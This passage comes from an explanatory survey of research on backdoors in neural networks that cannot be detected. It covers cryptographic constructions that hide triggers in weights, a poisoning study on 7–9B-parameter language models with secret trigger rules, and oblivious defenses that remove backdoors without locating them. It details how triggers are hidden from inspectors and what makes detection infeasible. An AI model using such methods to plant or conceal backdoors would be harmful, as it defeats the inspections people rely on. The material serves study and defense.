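In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) moved closer to networks in everyday use by backdooring pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers. They hid a faint signal under random noise in the fully connected layers. Their proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can detect slightly increased variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same assumption for networks with a single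 hidden layer of random ReLU units.

The honest networks in this proof are pretrained networks with the same kind of noise added, so the proof doesn't cover an inspector who could reject any network with unexplained noise in its weights. The experiments are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the noise alone doesn't change the network's predictions, but their backdoored networks lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy. A loss of 8 points would be enough to distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one. Either those networks failed to meet a condition of the theorem or they were too small for its guarantee to mean much. Still, three existing detectors performed poorly, with an average advantage of 0.12.

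*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes a backdoor that stays undetectable even if the inspector has unlimited computing power. The deep networks it considers begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and their later layers can neither greatly enlarge nor greatly shrink differences. The backdoor is unusual because it makes a very different input produce almost the same output as the original. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but finding one is infeasible. The attacker draws the first layer so that they know one pair in advance.

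Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could therefore find a pair without learning whether an attacker had planted it. However, the guarantee is looser than in the other constructions. For $n$ inputs compressed to $m$ numbers, the inspector's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers gives a bound of about 0.1, which is small but not negligible.

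### Whether the assumptions still hold

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that is much faster than earlier algorithms on very large lattices. It applies to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks had previously ignored this structure, in effect treating structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones.

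The random-feature theorem assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm finds short vectors in every lattice, so an algorithm that works only on structured lattices wouldn't refute it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and concludes that some of the other findings strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. Collins and colleagues also describe a later proof that bases the hardness of continuous learning with errors directly on that of ordinary learning with errors, so the case for its hardness no longer depends on the original quantum argument alone.

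| Construction | Undetectable to an inspector with | Networks covered | Assumption needed to hide the backdoor | Do the structured-lattice results weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Queries only | Any classifier | Secure signatures exist | No, many kinds of signature would do |
| Random features | All the weights | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Short vectors in general lattices are hard to find | No |
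| Obfuscation | All the weights | Any network that its developer obfuscates | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Not directly |
| Faint signal under noise | All the weights | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard | No |
| Known pair of inputs | All the weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None | No |

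Another 2026 result leaves these theorems intact. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. The backdoor theorems rely on a much weaker assumption, that certain problems take longer than polynomial time, and the new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. It also has no practical effect at realistic sizes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its fastest version is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

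The theorems also describe how the difficulty of detection grows with the size of the problem, so they don't guarantee that a backdoor of a particular size is safe from discovery. In the random-feature example, the secret lies in only 100 of the 10,000 inputs. A smaller trigger is less noticeable, but it also gives the inspector a smaller problem to solve.

### A pathway that exists but may be infeasible to find

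A backdoored network computes the attacker's output from its input and weights, so a complete mechanism always exists. The theorems concern what an inspector can learn about that mechanism in a reasonable time, which depends on the task.

| Task | Digital signature | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Tell from the weights that there is a backdoor | May be easy | Infeasible |
| Locate the mechanism in the weights | May be easy, because it is a separate circuit | Infeasible without a triggered input |
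| Find the attacker's secret | Infeasible | Infeasible without a triggered input |
| Make new triggered inputs after seeing one with its original | Infeasible | Easy, by subtraction |
| Remove the backdoor | Cut out the circuit | Draw new random features and retrain the output layer |

Finding the mechanism and finding the trigger are separate problems. An inspector might understand every step of a signature-based detector and still be unable to activate it. With random features, one triggered input and its original are enough to reveal the whole mechanism. Most studies of how backdoored networks operate begin with a known trigger. The theorems don't contradict these studies, but they limit what the same methods can achieve when the trigger is unknown.

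The theorems prove only that some backdoors can't be found, so an inspection that finds a common kind is still useful. But for the networks the theorems cover, a clean result doesn't prove that there is no backdoor.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. All these constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. A company that supplies a finished network has that control, so the threat is plausible, but someone who can only add examples to another developer's training data does not. Attacks such as Grond fall between these cases. They leave few traces in the weights and evade many current defences, but there is no proof that a better test would fail to detect them.

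### What poisoned data can't hide

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker who can only poison the training data could achieve the same secrecy as a digital signature. In a cryptographic backdoor, the attacker can easily apply the rule that separates triggered inputs from others, but nobody else can reconstruct it from examples.

Kaneko proves that poisoning can't produce this asymmetry if the rule affects training only through the labels. If training on $m$ examples, labelled as triggered or not, produces a network that follows the rule on new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with $m$ examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn it too. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples.

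The theorem covers ordinary dirty-label attacks, in which a secret key doesn't help the attacker because it can affect the weights only through the labels. It excludes attacks that edit weights, tamper with the random numbers or optimize the training inputs against the secret key, so it doesn't conflict with the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one backdoor, the trigger was a value of at least 512 at a secret position in the list. In the other, the trigger was a remainder of at least 512 when a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024. The attacker and defender each fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples. The table gives the range over the four models with 10,000 triggered examples. Accuracy is the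 average of the accuracies on triggered and untriggered inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules had a secret key, but only the one the attacker's model could learn worked as a backdoor. For the weighted sum, the model memorized many training examples without learning the rule. This rule uses only 16 numbers, too few to make it hard in the full cryptographic sense. The experiment therefore shows a limit of ordinary fine-tuning rather than of all algorithms.

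For triggers that require several strings to appear together, the attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples. The same was true of three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice. The attackers' models reached 79% to 90% accuracy and the defenders' 80% to 88%.

The main limitation is that the defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which are often the hardest thing to get. Kaneko tried to avoid this by using an existing trigger-search method to propose inputs, then labelling them by the backdoored model's response. This worked for triggers of up to eight strings, though it usually needed more examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

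The defender in the proof trains a new network to recognize the trigger and never examines the backdoored one, so the theorem isn't really about inspection either. The new network could block triggered inputs, but it wouldn't reveal which parts of the original network detect them. Kaneko explicitly separates reconstructing the rule from detecting or removing a backdoor. Poisoning could therefore still produce a backdoor that is hard to detect without examples.

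Kaneko also describes a related result by Christiano and colleagues, who studied defenders that must flag a triggered input when it arrives. They proved that this is feasible if the network belongs to an efficiently learnable class of functions. Assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, it is infeasible if the attacker can choose any function that a reasonably small circuit computes.

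### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first detecting them.

Their approach grew out of methods for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 8, and asks the program for 3 + 8, which is 1, and 4 − 8, which is 6. The user then asks for 1 + 6 and gets 7. The random number cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on whether the program can add 3 and 4 directly. One round uses three calls and fails at most about 45% of the time, so the majority answer over many rounds with different random numbers is very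 likely to be right.

A backdoor is harder to correct because the attacker chooses where the errors are. The researchers' solution queries the network only on inputs that individually look like random draws from the ordinary data. If the network were wrong on many of those, its accuracy would be visibly poor. The defender combines the answers into a prediction for the suspicious input, without relying on the network's answer to that input.

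The method requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender can produce an entire clean model for the yes-or-no functions. For linear and polynomial functions, the defender corrects one prediction at a time, which takes less computation. All of these methods treat the network as a black box, so they work even if the attacker has hidden the backdoor perfectly in the weights.

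No such relationship is known for recognizing objects in photographs or writing text. The 2022 paper also proposes a simpler method, which averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. This works only if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input and the trigger is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes ordinary predictions worse.
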